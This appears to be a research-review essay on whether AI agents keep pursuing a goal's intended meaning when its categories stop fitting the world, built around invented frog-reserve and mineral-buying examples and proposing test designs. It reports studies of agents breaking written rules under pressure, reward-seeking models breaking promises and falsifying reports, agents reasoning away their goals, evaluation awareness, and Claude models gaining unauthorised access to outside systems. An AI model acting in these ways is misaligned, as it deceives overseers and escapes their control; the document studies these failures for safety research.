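A summary can also keep an event but weaken its effect on what the agent does. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, stopped an agent at many points in its work and sampled what it would do next with different versions of its record. The agent's choices differed from those it made with the full history by 0.149 when the record had the latest events in full, 0.233 when it had them only in summary and 0.289 when it left them out. On this measure, summarising the latest events did about 60% as much damage as leaving them out.

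Min and colleagues observe that goal revisions and unexpected results matter because they should change what the agent does. The laboratory's letter is such a result. If it arrived just before a summary, the agent might have "two species, 480 and 40" in its notes and still behave much as it had the day before.

Summarising isn't always harmful, and what a scaffold keeps can matter more than how much it keeps. In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026), an agent completed 83% of its tasks with a summary that kept the facts about the current state of the task, compared with 80% with the full record. It completed 66% when the oldest messages were dropped instead to save the same amount of space.

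### The same model in different scaffolds

Neither trading study varied any part of the scaffold except the wording of the prompt. Arike and colleagues used simple agents and left more complex ones to future work. But the experiments on summarising held the model fixed while changing part of the scaffold, and other researchers have made similar comparisons.

*EdgeBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with and without a goal mode like the one in Codex, allowing twelve hours for each task. With the goal mode, GPT-5.4's average score rose from 26.1 to 31.8, while GPT-5.5's rose only from 42.6 to 43.1. Anthropic similarly found that a newer model no longer needed the context resets its predecessor had relied on. However, two models are too few to establish a trend, and the gains varied from task to task.

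*Mingbird* (2026) cites a larger effect. In a comparison by Starace of five models in three scaffolds, changing the scaffold moved a single model's score by up to 28 points. Like *EdgeBench*, this comparison measured success at tasks, which can improve because an agent stays on its goal or because its tools work better.

*RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) comes closer to measuring adherence. It changed only how a scaffold presented its memories about a user. In one test, the agent met 10 of 19 requirements when the scaffold presented the memories in their usual form, and 18 of 19 when it presented them as standing instructions. A general summary of the same memories didn't help (8 of 20). On a harder version, standing instructions raised the result from 8 of 19 to 15 of 19, but in two other tests they didn't increase the number met. The samples are small, but the change takes almost no effort.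 A reserve could store the staff's decision about the two species as an instruction rather than as a note about a past conversation.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes a scaffold for playing ARC-AGI-3 games in which ordinary code stores the agent's plan and decides which of the model's claims to accept. The agent never abandoned its plan while the scaffold stored it, but did so at essentially every step when Arjmandi removed the stored plan and changed nothing else.

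This result is less impressive than it sounds, because Arjmandi scored the agent against a plan that the code kept preparing in the background but no longer showed to the model, so the agent could hardly have followed it. The result also comes from one game, with two or three usable runs for each version, and the agent didn't complete a level in any of the project's 52 runs. Still, it shows that an agent's commitment to a plan can lie almost entirely in its scaffold.

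Arjmandi also distinguishes abandoning a plan from carrying it out on the wrong object. The scaffold prevented the second error with code that checked which object on the screen the agent had clicked. That works in a game where every object has a position. No comparable check could determine which animals the reserve agent should now take "striped frogs" to mean, because the frogs' positions aren't in doubt.

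### What stays fixed in the simulations

A scaffold can greatly help an agent stay on task, though the best models of late 2025 already needed little help to keep trading toward a clear goal. But in both trading studies, the categories never change. "Emissions" always means the tons of carbon dioxide per year that a tool reports. New stocks appear, but each belongs to one of two groups the researchers defined beforehand. Even when the agent switches goals, it only follows a rule it was given at the start, which specifies the new goal and when to adopt it.

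The researchers needed this stability to calculate a score, since they had to know which purchases were right. It also means they measured task persistence and not goal robustness. Suppose the fund learned halfway through that its figures for solar companies left out the emissions from manufacturing the panels, and that some of these companies were among the worst in the portfolio. An agent that ignored the news and kept buying the companies with the lowest old figures would still have a drift score of zero.

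## Whether training or reflection overrides the written goal

A scaffold can keep a goal in the prompt word for word while the agent acts on something else. Training gives a model tendencies, some of which conflict with its instructions. A capable agent may also reason about why it follows a goal and reach a conclusion that the goal's author wouldn't accept. Both matter more after a change of world model, because the agent then has to interpret a goal whose wording no longer determines what it should do.

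### Instructions that conflict with trained-in values

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) set up such conflicts for GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. Each model ran in OpenCode, an open-source coding scaffold that copies a file called AGENTS.md into the system prompt. One version of this file required the agent to send users' records to an analytics system with names and contact details intact, citing a legal agreement that allowed this. The opposite version required the agent to anonymise every record. Two other pairs of rules set security against convenience (writing test passwords into the code) and against speed (skipping a repeated login check).

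Each run consisted of 12 programming tasks in random order. There were ten runs for each version, both with and without pressure. The pressure came from comments in the code the agent was editing. The mildest were tips from a colleague, and the strongest included a notice that outside auditors had found a critical privacy problem. To score each task, Saebo and colleagues searched the agent's code for text such as "anonymize=True".

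Without the comments, GPT-5 mini followed the rule to send raw records. With comments in favour of privacy, it broke that rule almost every time, and Haiku 4.5 also drifted significantly. When the rule required anonymity and the comments favoured complete data, both models nearly always kept to the rule. Grok Code Fast 1 instead drifted away from privacy, sending raw records against its instructions and telling the user that it was doing so. When pressured to repeat the login check, GPT-5 mini went from no violations to 100% by the ninth step, though the other two models rarely broke the login rule.

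A general habit of following the latest text can't explain why GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 gave way in only one direction. Trained-in values explain this better, but they don't explain every violation. A second AI model, which checked only for deliberate violations, found none in some runs where the text search had counted several, so those were probably mistakes. Every pair of rules involved security or privacy, and agents may not drift the same way when the choice is between, say, readable code and fast code.

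The comments also said that auditors had found a problem. If that was true, the people who wrote AGENTS.md might have wanted the agent to stop sending raw data and approved of its new reading of their rule. But anyone who can edit the code can also write a false comment. An agent that asked before changing course would be safe whether or not the comment was true.

At the reserve, a value the model learned in training could help at first and cause trouble later. If the model tends to protect endangered species, it will probably respond to the laboratory's letter by concentrating on the 40 rarer frogs, as the staff would want. But if the staff then write back that another reserve is breeding the rarer species, so the agent should look after the other 480 frogs, the same tendency would work against its instructions. Every later email about extinction would make the model more likely to favor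 the rarer frogs.

### Preferences that affect advice but not effort

A model can express a preference without acting on it. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five unnamed leading models. They asked each model to choose one from every pair of 72 possible donation recipients, and turned the choices into a ranking. For the 36 recipients that the models also ranked directly, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement.

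In separate conversations, when a user asked which of two entities to donate to, the models' recommendations correlated with these preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about entities they liked less. Their preferences affected the quality of their work much less. Slama and colleagues gave the models reading questions and told them that correct answers would earn money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. On longer tasks with tools, preferences had no detectable effect.

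*Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes a similar result for writing. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, in which the winning entry would pay for an outcome such as saving 60 giant pandas. No model wrote reliably better for the outcomes it had said it preferred, and even 1,000 human lives made no difference. Instructions to try harder did improve the writing, while harmful prizes, such as research on bioweapons, made it worse overall. One reader objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. The reply was that the harmful prizes had an effect in the same prompts, but this answers only part of the objection, because a model trained to avoid harm might react to the word "bioweapons" whether or not it believed in the prize.

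Given this result, a reserve agent that preferred herons to frogs would probably still mend the frogs' fences just as carefully, which is encouraging for persistence. Its preference could have more influence on rebinding, because choosing between two readings of "500 striped frogs" is more like giving advice than like writing a good essay. Slama and colleagues also told the models that the donation decision was subjective, which may have encouraged them to use their own preferences. An ambiguous goal could have the same effect.

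The staff also can't count on a model's expressed values to carry over from one situation to another. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models expressed concern for other people and the environment, then favoured their own payoff in three strategic games more than one would predict from those answers. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tested whether leading models' moral verdicts were stable and responded sensibly to higher stakes. The same model could score at the top in one scenario and near the bottom in another.

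### Working for the grader

Reinforcement learning, in which an automatic *grader* scores the model's work, could also teach a model to pursue the reward itself. A model that tries to get a high score behaves exactly like one that tries to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the right things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart.

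Højmark and colleagues further trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts describing a world where the grader wanted one thing and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with those wishes swapped. Any consistent difference between the copies' behaviour then showed whose wishes the model followed. They used documents instead of stating the grader's wishes in the prompt because a capable model might recognise such a prompt as a test and do whatever it thought the testers wanted.

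They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
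|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The copies that broke their promise 40% and 87% of the time had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, so the late version usually acted against what it had learned about its developers' wishes. In a second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report, its beliefs about the grader again made a much larger difference late in training. The same trend appeared in trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The grader's influence grew over the training run, while the relative influence of users and OpenAI's leadership changed comparatively little.

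This evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and models with safety training may behave better. But there are signs of something similar elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

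A reward-seeking agent would also have a rebinding problem. Højmark and colleagues point out that the approval it was tracking is undefined when there is no grader. Nobody is training the reserve agent while it works, so it would have to treat something else as the grader. That might be the staff, a monitoring program or the spreadsheet cell that turns green at 500, and the written goal has no influence on the choice.

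Training might also change the concepts a model uses. The invented documents work only if the model's own idea of a grader roughly matches the one they describe. Højmark and colleagues think it currently does, but they warn that much more reinforcement learning could give models an ontology that ordinary documents can't express well.

### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a description of AI assistants that offers more grounds for optimism. A language model learns to imitate a vast range of people and fictional characters by learning to predict text. In this account, later training picks out and refines one character, called the Assistant. To predict what an AI assistant will do in an unfamiliar situation, one should therefore ask what that character would do.

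The account explains some puzzling experiments. When researchers trained a model to write code with security flaws, it expressed a desire to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. A person who secretly plants flaws is probably malicious, so the training had made the Assistant more like a malicious character. When the users in the training examples openly asked for insecure code, the same code did not have this effect, because the Assistant was just following instructions. Marks and colleagues also cite evidence that assistants mostly reuse concepts learned from text. In one comparison, under 1% of the internal features researchers identified were specific to the model's later training.

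If this account is right, the reserve agent should act like a knowledgeable and conscientious employee and tell the staff about the second species. Its training need not have included anything quite like the laboratory's letter, because the character includes ways of dealing with surprises. A reward-seeking agent would work out what was likely to be scored, and 520 passes the test. But it would also report the second species if it expected a grader to reward raising doubts, so one good response wouldn't show which account was correct. An agent ruled by a few strong values would choose the reading closest to those values, whatever the staff had meant.

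Real agents may combine these tendencies, since a character can also care about scoring well. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. On one extreme view, the model is an alien creature, nicknamed a shoggoth, that wears the Assistant as a mask while pursuing its own goals. On the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own.

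They also describe a possibility between these extremes, in which the model switches between characters to achieve something none of them is trying to achieve. Suppose training rewards a model for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to lie, or it might switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who honestly doesn't know. A model rewarded for reporting that targets have been met might likewise switch to a character who hasn't understood the laboratory's letter.

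Marks and colleagues hadn't noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning. They think it could weaken if developers train agents for settings very unlike human life, such as working directly with genomic data or operating hundreds of factories. The account is therefore more reassuring about the two species of frog than about a reserve agent that thinks only in terms of genes and nutrients, because no character in the agent's training text thought that way.

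### An agent that asks what its goal is for

Tendencies learned in training can affect an agent even if it never thinks about its goals. Seth Herd argued in 2023 that written goals might make agents easier to align, but he later became concerned about agents that do think about their goals, as he explains in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025).

His argument starts with an ordinary skill. An agent on a long task divides its goal into subgoals, and after finishing one it has to recall what that subgoal was for. In his example, an agent evaluating a product finishes sorting the real reviews from the fake ones, then remembers that it did this to judge the product and that the user asked for that judgement. Developers train agents to do this well because long tasks depend on it.

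Usually the agent would stop there and deliver the result. But it could also ask why it was following the user's goal. Only a label distinguishes that goal from the subgoals below it, and the agent has learned that working on a subgoal without understanding its purpose can waste effort. No file contains the answer this time, because whatever makes the model follow users' instructions is spread through its weights, where neither the model nor its developers can simply read it.

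The agent would then have to infer an answer, perhaps by imagining a situation far from its training, such as running the world, and asking what helpfulness would require. Tendencies that produced good behaviour in training might lead to strange conclusions in such a situation. The agent could decide that its goal is to follow instructions, or to be helpful and honest as its creators intended. But it might decide that "helpfulness" really means acting on whatever text came earlier in its context, in which case it could write its own instructions. An agent with a memory could save this conclusion, so one odd line of reasoning might have lasting effects.

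This is a difficulty for anyone who wants an agent to cope with a change of ontology. The reserve agent has to ask what its target was for, though the staff can answer that. It doesn't need to know why it obeys the staff at all, which is a question about its own training, to protect the right frogs. But Herd sees no sharp line that would stop an agent's reasoning from moving from the first question to the second.

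### Whether the goal would survive

Herd considers several reasons for hope. A model that behaves well might also choose good goals when it reflects, or decide that it has no deeper goals and carry on as before. Training on long tasks penalises an agent for abandoning its task. Developers could also train models specifically not to question their highest goals, and use scaffolds to catch them if they do.

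He doubts any of these will work indefinitely. Once a model stops changing goals in training, the training no longer strengthens its resistance to such changes, so that resistance may be only just strong enough for the training tasks. The same training also teaches a model to stick to almost any goal for the length of a task, including one it has chosen itself. Training a model not to examine its goals means expecting it to understand every complicated system except itself, and he thinks this restriction would eventually fail. Like Byrnes, he thinks language models lack the brain mechanisms that keep people's values from drifting as they learn. Still, he thinks the safeguards might last long enough for such agents to help align their successors.

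One commenter replied that reasoning about a goal is different from changing it. People can wonder why they get thirsty, but they can't decide to stop being thirsty. Developers have used so much computing power to make language models follow instructions that this tendency may be almost as basic as thirst. The commenter thought a model was more likely to have learned a slightly wrong version of following instructions than to reason its way out of following them.

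The comparison with thirst only partly holds, because hunger strikers still feel hungry but act on a goal they reached by reasoning. A slightly wrong version of following instructions is also the kind of thing Herd expects reflection to bring out, so the commenter's view is closer to his than it first appears.

As of September 2025, Herd had found no experiment that tested this risk directly, so he relied partly on anecdotes. In long conversations, some versions of GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and to want to survive. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 drifted into a state of "spiritual bliss" within 50 turns in about 13% of certain automated tests, even when it had a specific task. These cases show that a long conversation can move a model away from its assigned role, but neither started with a model examining its instructions.

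### Reflection that fixes a goal in place

A goal is *reflectively stable* if it survives the agent's own reasoning about it. Herd thinks reflection might sometimes produce this stability. An agent with several open-ended goals may notice that they compete for its time, and that a later change of mind could keep it from achieving the most important one. It would then have a reason to rank its goals and write notes that bind its future self.

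He once hoped that an agent would lock in its goals early and so preserve the one its developers had written. He now expects an agent to check which of its goals are really the most important before locking any in, which would lead it back to the dangerous question. He saw one encouraging sign. When he prompted Claude Opus 4.1 to reason about its goals at length, it suggested, largely on its own initiative, that it should prevent its future self from reinterpreting them.

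However, a goal can be reflectively stable without being robust. If the reserve agent had committed to "at least 500 in total" before the laboratory's letter arrived, its goal would have been very stable but would not have protected the rarer frogs. The agent would have done better to commit to serving the staff's purpose and accepting their corrections, while remaining willing to revise what "striped frogs" referred to.

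### Two experiments with GPT-4

The closest experimental work Herd found was *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024). It tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Its premise was that an agent on a long task must be able to step back from a plan that isn't working. If this skill is very general, the agent could reconsider higher and higher levels of its plan, including goals that its developers need it to keep.

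In one experiment, the models had to solve quadratic equations by factoring and use the quadratic formula only if necessary. Lucassen and colleagues interrupted the solutions at regular intervals and asked whether the model should change its method. GPT-4 became more likely to recommend a change just before it made one, while GPT-3.5-turbo did not. This suggested that stronger models were better at reconsidering their method at the right time. The experiment was supposed to use only equations that can't be factored, but both solutions printed in the paper involve equations that can. One is 2x² − 32x + 78 = 0, which factors into 2(x − 3)(x − 13) = 0, so the models didn't always need to switch.

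In another experiment, Lucassen and colleagues asked the models which cards they would rather have in the deck-building game Dominion. Sometimes the models' choices went in a circle, with card A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. GPT-4 produced fewer circles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers pointed one out, GPT-4 chose to remove it every time, across six versions of the prompt, and GPT-3.5-turbo did not.

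They took this as a sign that more capable models are more likely to abandon unstable preferences once they consider them, which could be dangerous if a model's good behaviour depends on such preferences. But a player who removes a circle is more likely to win, so GPT-4 was revising its view of the cards in a way that served the purpose of the game. The reserve agent should treat its count of striped frogs the same way. GPT-4's revision is only weak evidence that it would also have revised the purpose itself.

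### What the scaffold can and can't prevent

Reinserting the goal prevents an agent from forgetting it, but forgetting wasn't the main problem in Saebo and colleagues' experiments, where the rule was in the system prompt the whole time. Herd adds that a reflective agent might notice that a script keeps placing a goal in its reasoning and reject the goal as attempted mind control. He once hoped to build agents from models with few goals of their own, so that the scaffold could supply the goal. He now expects training for long tasks to make models more goal-directed, which would leave the scaffold with less influence.

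Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggested having a second model check every plan. This should work well when a violation is easy to recognise. In the privacy experiment, a few lines of ordinary code could have blocked every raw record. Herd suggests reviewing changes to memory as well, which could stop an agent from saving a mistaken conclusion about its goals.

But the reviewer also has values from training. If one copy of GPT-5 mini decides to anonymise records against its instructions, another copy may well approve. An agent that knows about the review could also learn to write acceptable reasons for a plan it chose on other grounds. A reward-seeking agent might treat the reviewer as its new grader. It would then report the second species of frog only if the reviewer checked for such things and not just the total.

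Finally, the scaffold can allow only staff to edit the goal file. This stops the agent from rewriting its own instructions after an odd train of thought, though it should still be able to propose a change when the wording becomes ambiguous. But locking the file doesn't make the model obey it. GPT-5 mini, for example, broke the rules in AGENTS.md without editing the file.

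## What would distinguish goal robustness from task persistence

The reserve agent's reports would look the same for a year whether it was trying to keep the frogs from dying out, hold a number above 500, or please whoever graded its work. We could tell which aim it was pursuing only in a situation where these aims required different actions. The drift studies never created such a situation because their categories stayed fixed.

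### What a test needs

The test should first give the agent a goal stated in one ontology and enough ordinary work to show that it can pursue that goal. The agent then has to learn something that shows the goal's categories don't fit the world. Learning that a pond has dried up would only test replanning, because the goal's categories would still apply. The agent should make the discovery during its work, through a letter or a run of odd readings. Nobody should tell it that its goal has become ambiguous, because noticing this is a large part of rebinding.

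Next, the agent must face cases in which the old label and the intended meaning call for different actions. At the reserve, it could have to choose between saving a pond full of common frogs and saving one that holds the last rare ones. Mending a fence that protects both species wouldn't show whether the agent is following the label or the meaning, since both call for the repair.

The people who set the goal, or others who know its purpose, should also decide separately which action is right in each case before the agent runs. Researchers who see the agent's choices first can find a reading of the goal that excuses almost any of them. Only the cases on which the judges agree should count towards the main score. When they disagree, the agent should ask, or at least avoid doing anything irreversible.

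Anthropic has given similar advice about safety evaluations in general. According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company wants subject experts to decide what counts as an appropriate response and developers to check AI graders against human experts. Such checks would be essential here, because a grader built on a language model might misread "striped frogs" as the agent did and mark the mistake as correct.

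The company also warns against measuring the wrong behaviour. A model that refuses every question about suicide scores well on refusals but fails the person who needs help. In a rebinding test, an agent could score well by asking for clarification of every instruction. The test should therefore include discoveries that don't change what the goal means, and needless questions about them should lower the score.

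### Measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) develops a formal measure from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. The measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better we predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a particular goal than by guessing at random.

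In their example, a mouse finds cheese on its left or right with equal probability and moves toward it 80% of the time. To predict the mouse, MacDermott and colleagues imagine a range of mice that want the cheese with different levels of skill, and that otherwise behave as randomly as possible. The probability that such a mouse takes an action is proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the value of the result and β represents skill. If the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, the best fit is β = ln 2, which gives a probability of 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8 for moving toward the cheese. The average logarithm of the probability that this model assigns to the real mouse's choices is

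0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

Random guessing gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always reached the cheese would get the maximum of 0.69, as would one that always avoided it, because both behaviors are equally unlikely to happen by chance.

MEG describes behaviour only in the circumstances where researchers observe it. Before the laboratory's letter, a goal about the total and a goal about extinction would fit the reserve agent's behaviour about equally well. MacDermott and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that a system's true goals may continue to predict its behaviour when circumstances change, while spurious ones stop doing so. They leave separating the two to future work.

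One of their theorems implies that watching the agent for longer before the discovery wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the agent can affect extinction only by changing the number of striped frogs. Its behaviour will then fit some goal about that number at least as well as any goal about extinction, so an observer may be unable to tell whether the agent values the number itself or only uses it as a means. The discovery removes this obstacle because the agent can now protect one species without changing the total.

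The result also depends on which variables the researchers choose. If they measured only the total, an agent that correctly shifted its focus to the 40 rarer frogs would seem to have abandoned its goal.

Nor does MEG separate effort from ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, did this by comparing a model's result with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

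GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower. Each measurement of a block was typically off by about 10%, so the model needed to average several. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately each model estimated a block's height when that was its whole task. They then simulated the towers the model would build if it made full use of that ability. GD would be 2/3 if random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated towers averaged 18 cm and the model's actual towers averaged 17 cm.

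Every model took fewer measurements when estimating block heights was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but the model still performed well below its abilities. These models date from early 2025 or before and had no scaffolds, so today's agents may be more thorough.

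The comparison with ability would be useful in a rebinding test, but a high GD score isn't enough to show goal robustness. Everitt and colleagues measured only effort toward the goal in the prompt, and the meaning of that goal never changed. An agent could use all its abilities to count striped frogs and get the maximum score while one of the species died out.

### An invented example

Suppose a water company tells two agents to buy velite, a green mineral it uses to remove lead from drinking water. Both agents identify velite with 98% accuracy from its colour and hardness. Then a laboratory finds that velite is two substances that look alike, only one of which removes lead. The useful substance also has a grey form that nobody had called velite. The agents now receive a chemical reading for every sample, but their instruction is still to buy velite.

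The company's engineers examine 100 new samples before the agents see them, and agree that the agents should buy the 60 that remove lead and reject the other 40. Agent A buys 57 of the 60 and 3 of the 40, so 57 + 37 = 94 of its decisions are right. Agent B buys 38 of the 60 and 30 of the 40, so 38 + 10 = 48 are right. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the agents' scores before the discovery, which were identical.

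Agent B might be confused, or it might be following the old label. The table includes a third agent, C, with the same totals as B, to show how to tell these two explanations apart.

| Kind of sample | Number | A buys | B buys | C buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes lead, passes the old test | 38 | 38 | 38 | 24 |
| Removes lead, fails the old test | 22 | 19 | 0 | 14 |
| Doesn't remove lead, passes the old test | 30 | 3 | 30 | 22 |
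| Doesn't remove lead, fails the old test | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Agent B bought every sample that passed the old test and none that failed it, so it has perfect task persistence and no goal robustness. Agent C bought roughly two-thirds of everything and doesn't seem to follow either standard.

The middle two rows contain the 52 samples on which the old test and the company's purpose disagree. Agent A got 46 of these right, B got none and C got 22. B made no mistakes on the other 48 samples, so researchers who happened to choose only such cases would have given it 100%.

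The 52 decisions aren't independent evidence, however. An agent may decide once what "velite" now means and apply that reading to every sample, so one lucky interpretation would produce dozens of correct purchases. Researchers would need to test agents on many different discoveries, each with its own samples. They should also continue each run until the scaffold has summarised the record several times, to see whether agent A keeps buying the grey form.

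### Swapping the scaffold and the model

Agent A's success could come from its model or its scaffold. To find out which, researchers can keep the model, change the scaffold and count how many of the 100 decisions change. They can then restore the original scaffold, change the model and count again.

The researchers also need to run the unchanged agent twice, because some decisions may change by chance. If the second run changes 3 decisions, a new scaffold changes 7 and a new model changes 45, the agent's reading of "velite" depends mostly on its model. If the last two numbers were swapped, it would depend mostly on the scaffold. Researchers should count corrections and new mistakes separately, because a change that fixes five decisions and spoils five others alters ten decisions without improving accuracy.

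A single pair of swaps can still mislead. A strong model might make good use of a file that explains why the company buys velite, while a weaker one ignores it. The file would then seem essential or useless depending on which model the researchers tried first. To avoid this, they should run every model in every scaffold.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used a crossed design of this kind for a different question. It collected transcripts of real work by six models, then had all six judge whether each transcript came from a test. Which model had produced a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the judgements. The same calculation could divide the variation in an agent's purchases among its model, its scaffold and particular combinations of the two.

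A scaffold can also supply part of the answer. If it prompts the model after every document to check whether any category in its goal has split, the score may improve greatly, but the programmer has already done part of the work of recognizing the change. This is a sensible way to build a purchasing agent. To find out whether the scaffold helps with changes of ontology in general, though, researchers should test it on discoveries its programmer didn't anticipate, such as a category that disappears altogether.

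Access to staff needs similar care. When an agent asks the engineers what to buy, the engineers rebind the goal, so the agent deserves credit only for noticing the problem and acting on their answer. Runs in which the engineers don't reply would show what the agent can do alone.

### Familiar discoveries and old habits

A model might do well by recalling how people resolved a similar case. For example, jade turned out to be two minerals, and biologists stopped classing whales as fish. Both cases are in models' training data. Using an invented mineral prevents a model from recalling the answer, but it could still recognize the pattern of one thing turning out to be two.

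The discoveries should therefore range from ordinary splits to new predictive models in which nothing corresponds to the old categories. How quickly an agent's score falls along this range would be more informative than its score on velite alone.

Agent B may have just continued the pattern of purchases in its record, as some of the models in Menon and colleagues' experiments did. To test this, researchers could give the same model the instruction, the company's purpose, the report and the samples, but no purchase history. If it buys the right samples, the history probably kept it from doing so before. If it still buys by colour, the history can't be the main reason.

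Everitt and colleagues had a related problem when they counted how many times a model measured a block as an alternative sign of goal-directedness. Weaker models sometimes got stuck in a loop and repeated the same command, which looked like determination.

### Inability or the wrong goal

An agent may also buy the wrong samples because it can't interpret the chemical readings or has misunderstood the report, much as Arghal and colleagues' agent seems to have misread its grid.

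In separate conversations, researchers could ask the model which samples remove lead, why the company buys velite and which samples the engineers would want. Suppose agent B's model answers the last question correctly for 90 of the 100 samples. Buying at random would produce 50 correct decisions on average, and B made 48. By Everitt and colleagues' formula, B's score is (48 − 50) / (90 − 50) = −0.05. The model could work out what the company wanted, but the agent did not use that ability.

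Questions such as what the engineers wanted might prompt an agent to connect the report with its instruction for the first time. A poor score would then mean that the agent hadn't noticed the problem, not that it had noticed and preferred the old label. The agent's written reasoning may help separate these explanations, although it may be incomplete.

Repeating each decision would provide more evidence. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) discusses Anthropic research that measured how consistently models answer the same problem over many attempts. The models' errors became more scattered as tasks got harder. The researchers concluded that future AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

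In the velite example, agent C fits that description and agent B doesn't. B would reject the same grey sample every time. Kinne objects that consistency shows only whether a model's answers agree with one another, and that the method needs well-defined correct answers, which open-ended work often lacks. A change of ontology can remove the correct answers researchers had been using, so they can't tell consistent success from consistent failure until people have judged the new cases.

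### Agents that notice the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A neat discovery followed immediately by decisions that depend on it looks a lot like a test. An agent that recognised the test might report the second substance because the testers obviously wanted it to, then ignore a similar letter at a real reserve. It might also take less care in a test because nobody would drink the water.

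Li and colleagues credit Needham and colleagues (2025) with the first systematic measurement of this ability. Needham and colleagues used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and reported AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The highest AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

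Li and colleagues updated the method with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Because the best wording differed between models, they chose up to five questions for each. The 12 models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. The trend seems to have continued. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

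These scores measure how well a model can identify tests when asked. They don't show that it does so unprompted while working, or that doing so changes its behaviour. Reading its reasoning helps only partly, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple probes inside all six models examined could distinguish test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers changed a model's safety-related behaviour by altering its internal signals of test awareness.

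A rebinding test could make the discovery less conspicuous by placing it among routine letters and having weeks of simulated work pass before it matters. Researchers could then measure how recognisable the test still is with Li and colleagues' software, which accepts any evaluation written for Inspect, a widely used testing framework. If agents buy the right samples only in the runs they can most easily identify as tests, their scores are weak evidence of what they would do at a real company.

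Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates the opposite mistake. An evaluation partner told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In four incidents, the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and the description they had been given made these attacks look like part of an exercise.

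People disagreed about how to interpret this. According to a list of criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a consequence of the configuration error rather than evidence of misaligned goals. The company later retreated from that letter. A designed test would make such disputes easier to settle, because the testers would decide beforehand how much evidence of a real network should make an agent stop.

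### How much a good result could rule out

Any test covers a limited number of situations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses the much broader question of whether misalignment in the company's models could lead to catastrophic harm. It concludes that the risk is low, and that severe misalignment across most situations is very unlikely to have gone undetected. But it warns that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and that some misalignment that appears only in particular contexts may be harder to find than expected. A goal that fails only after a change of ontology would be an example of this context-dependent kind of misalignment.

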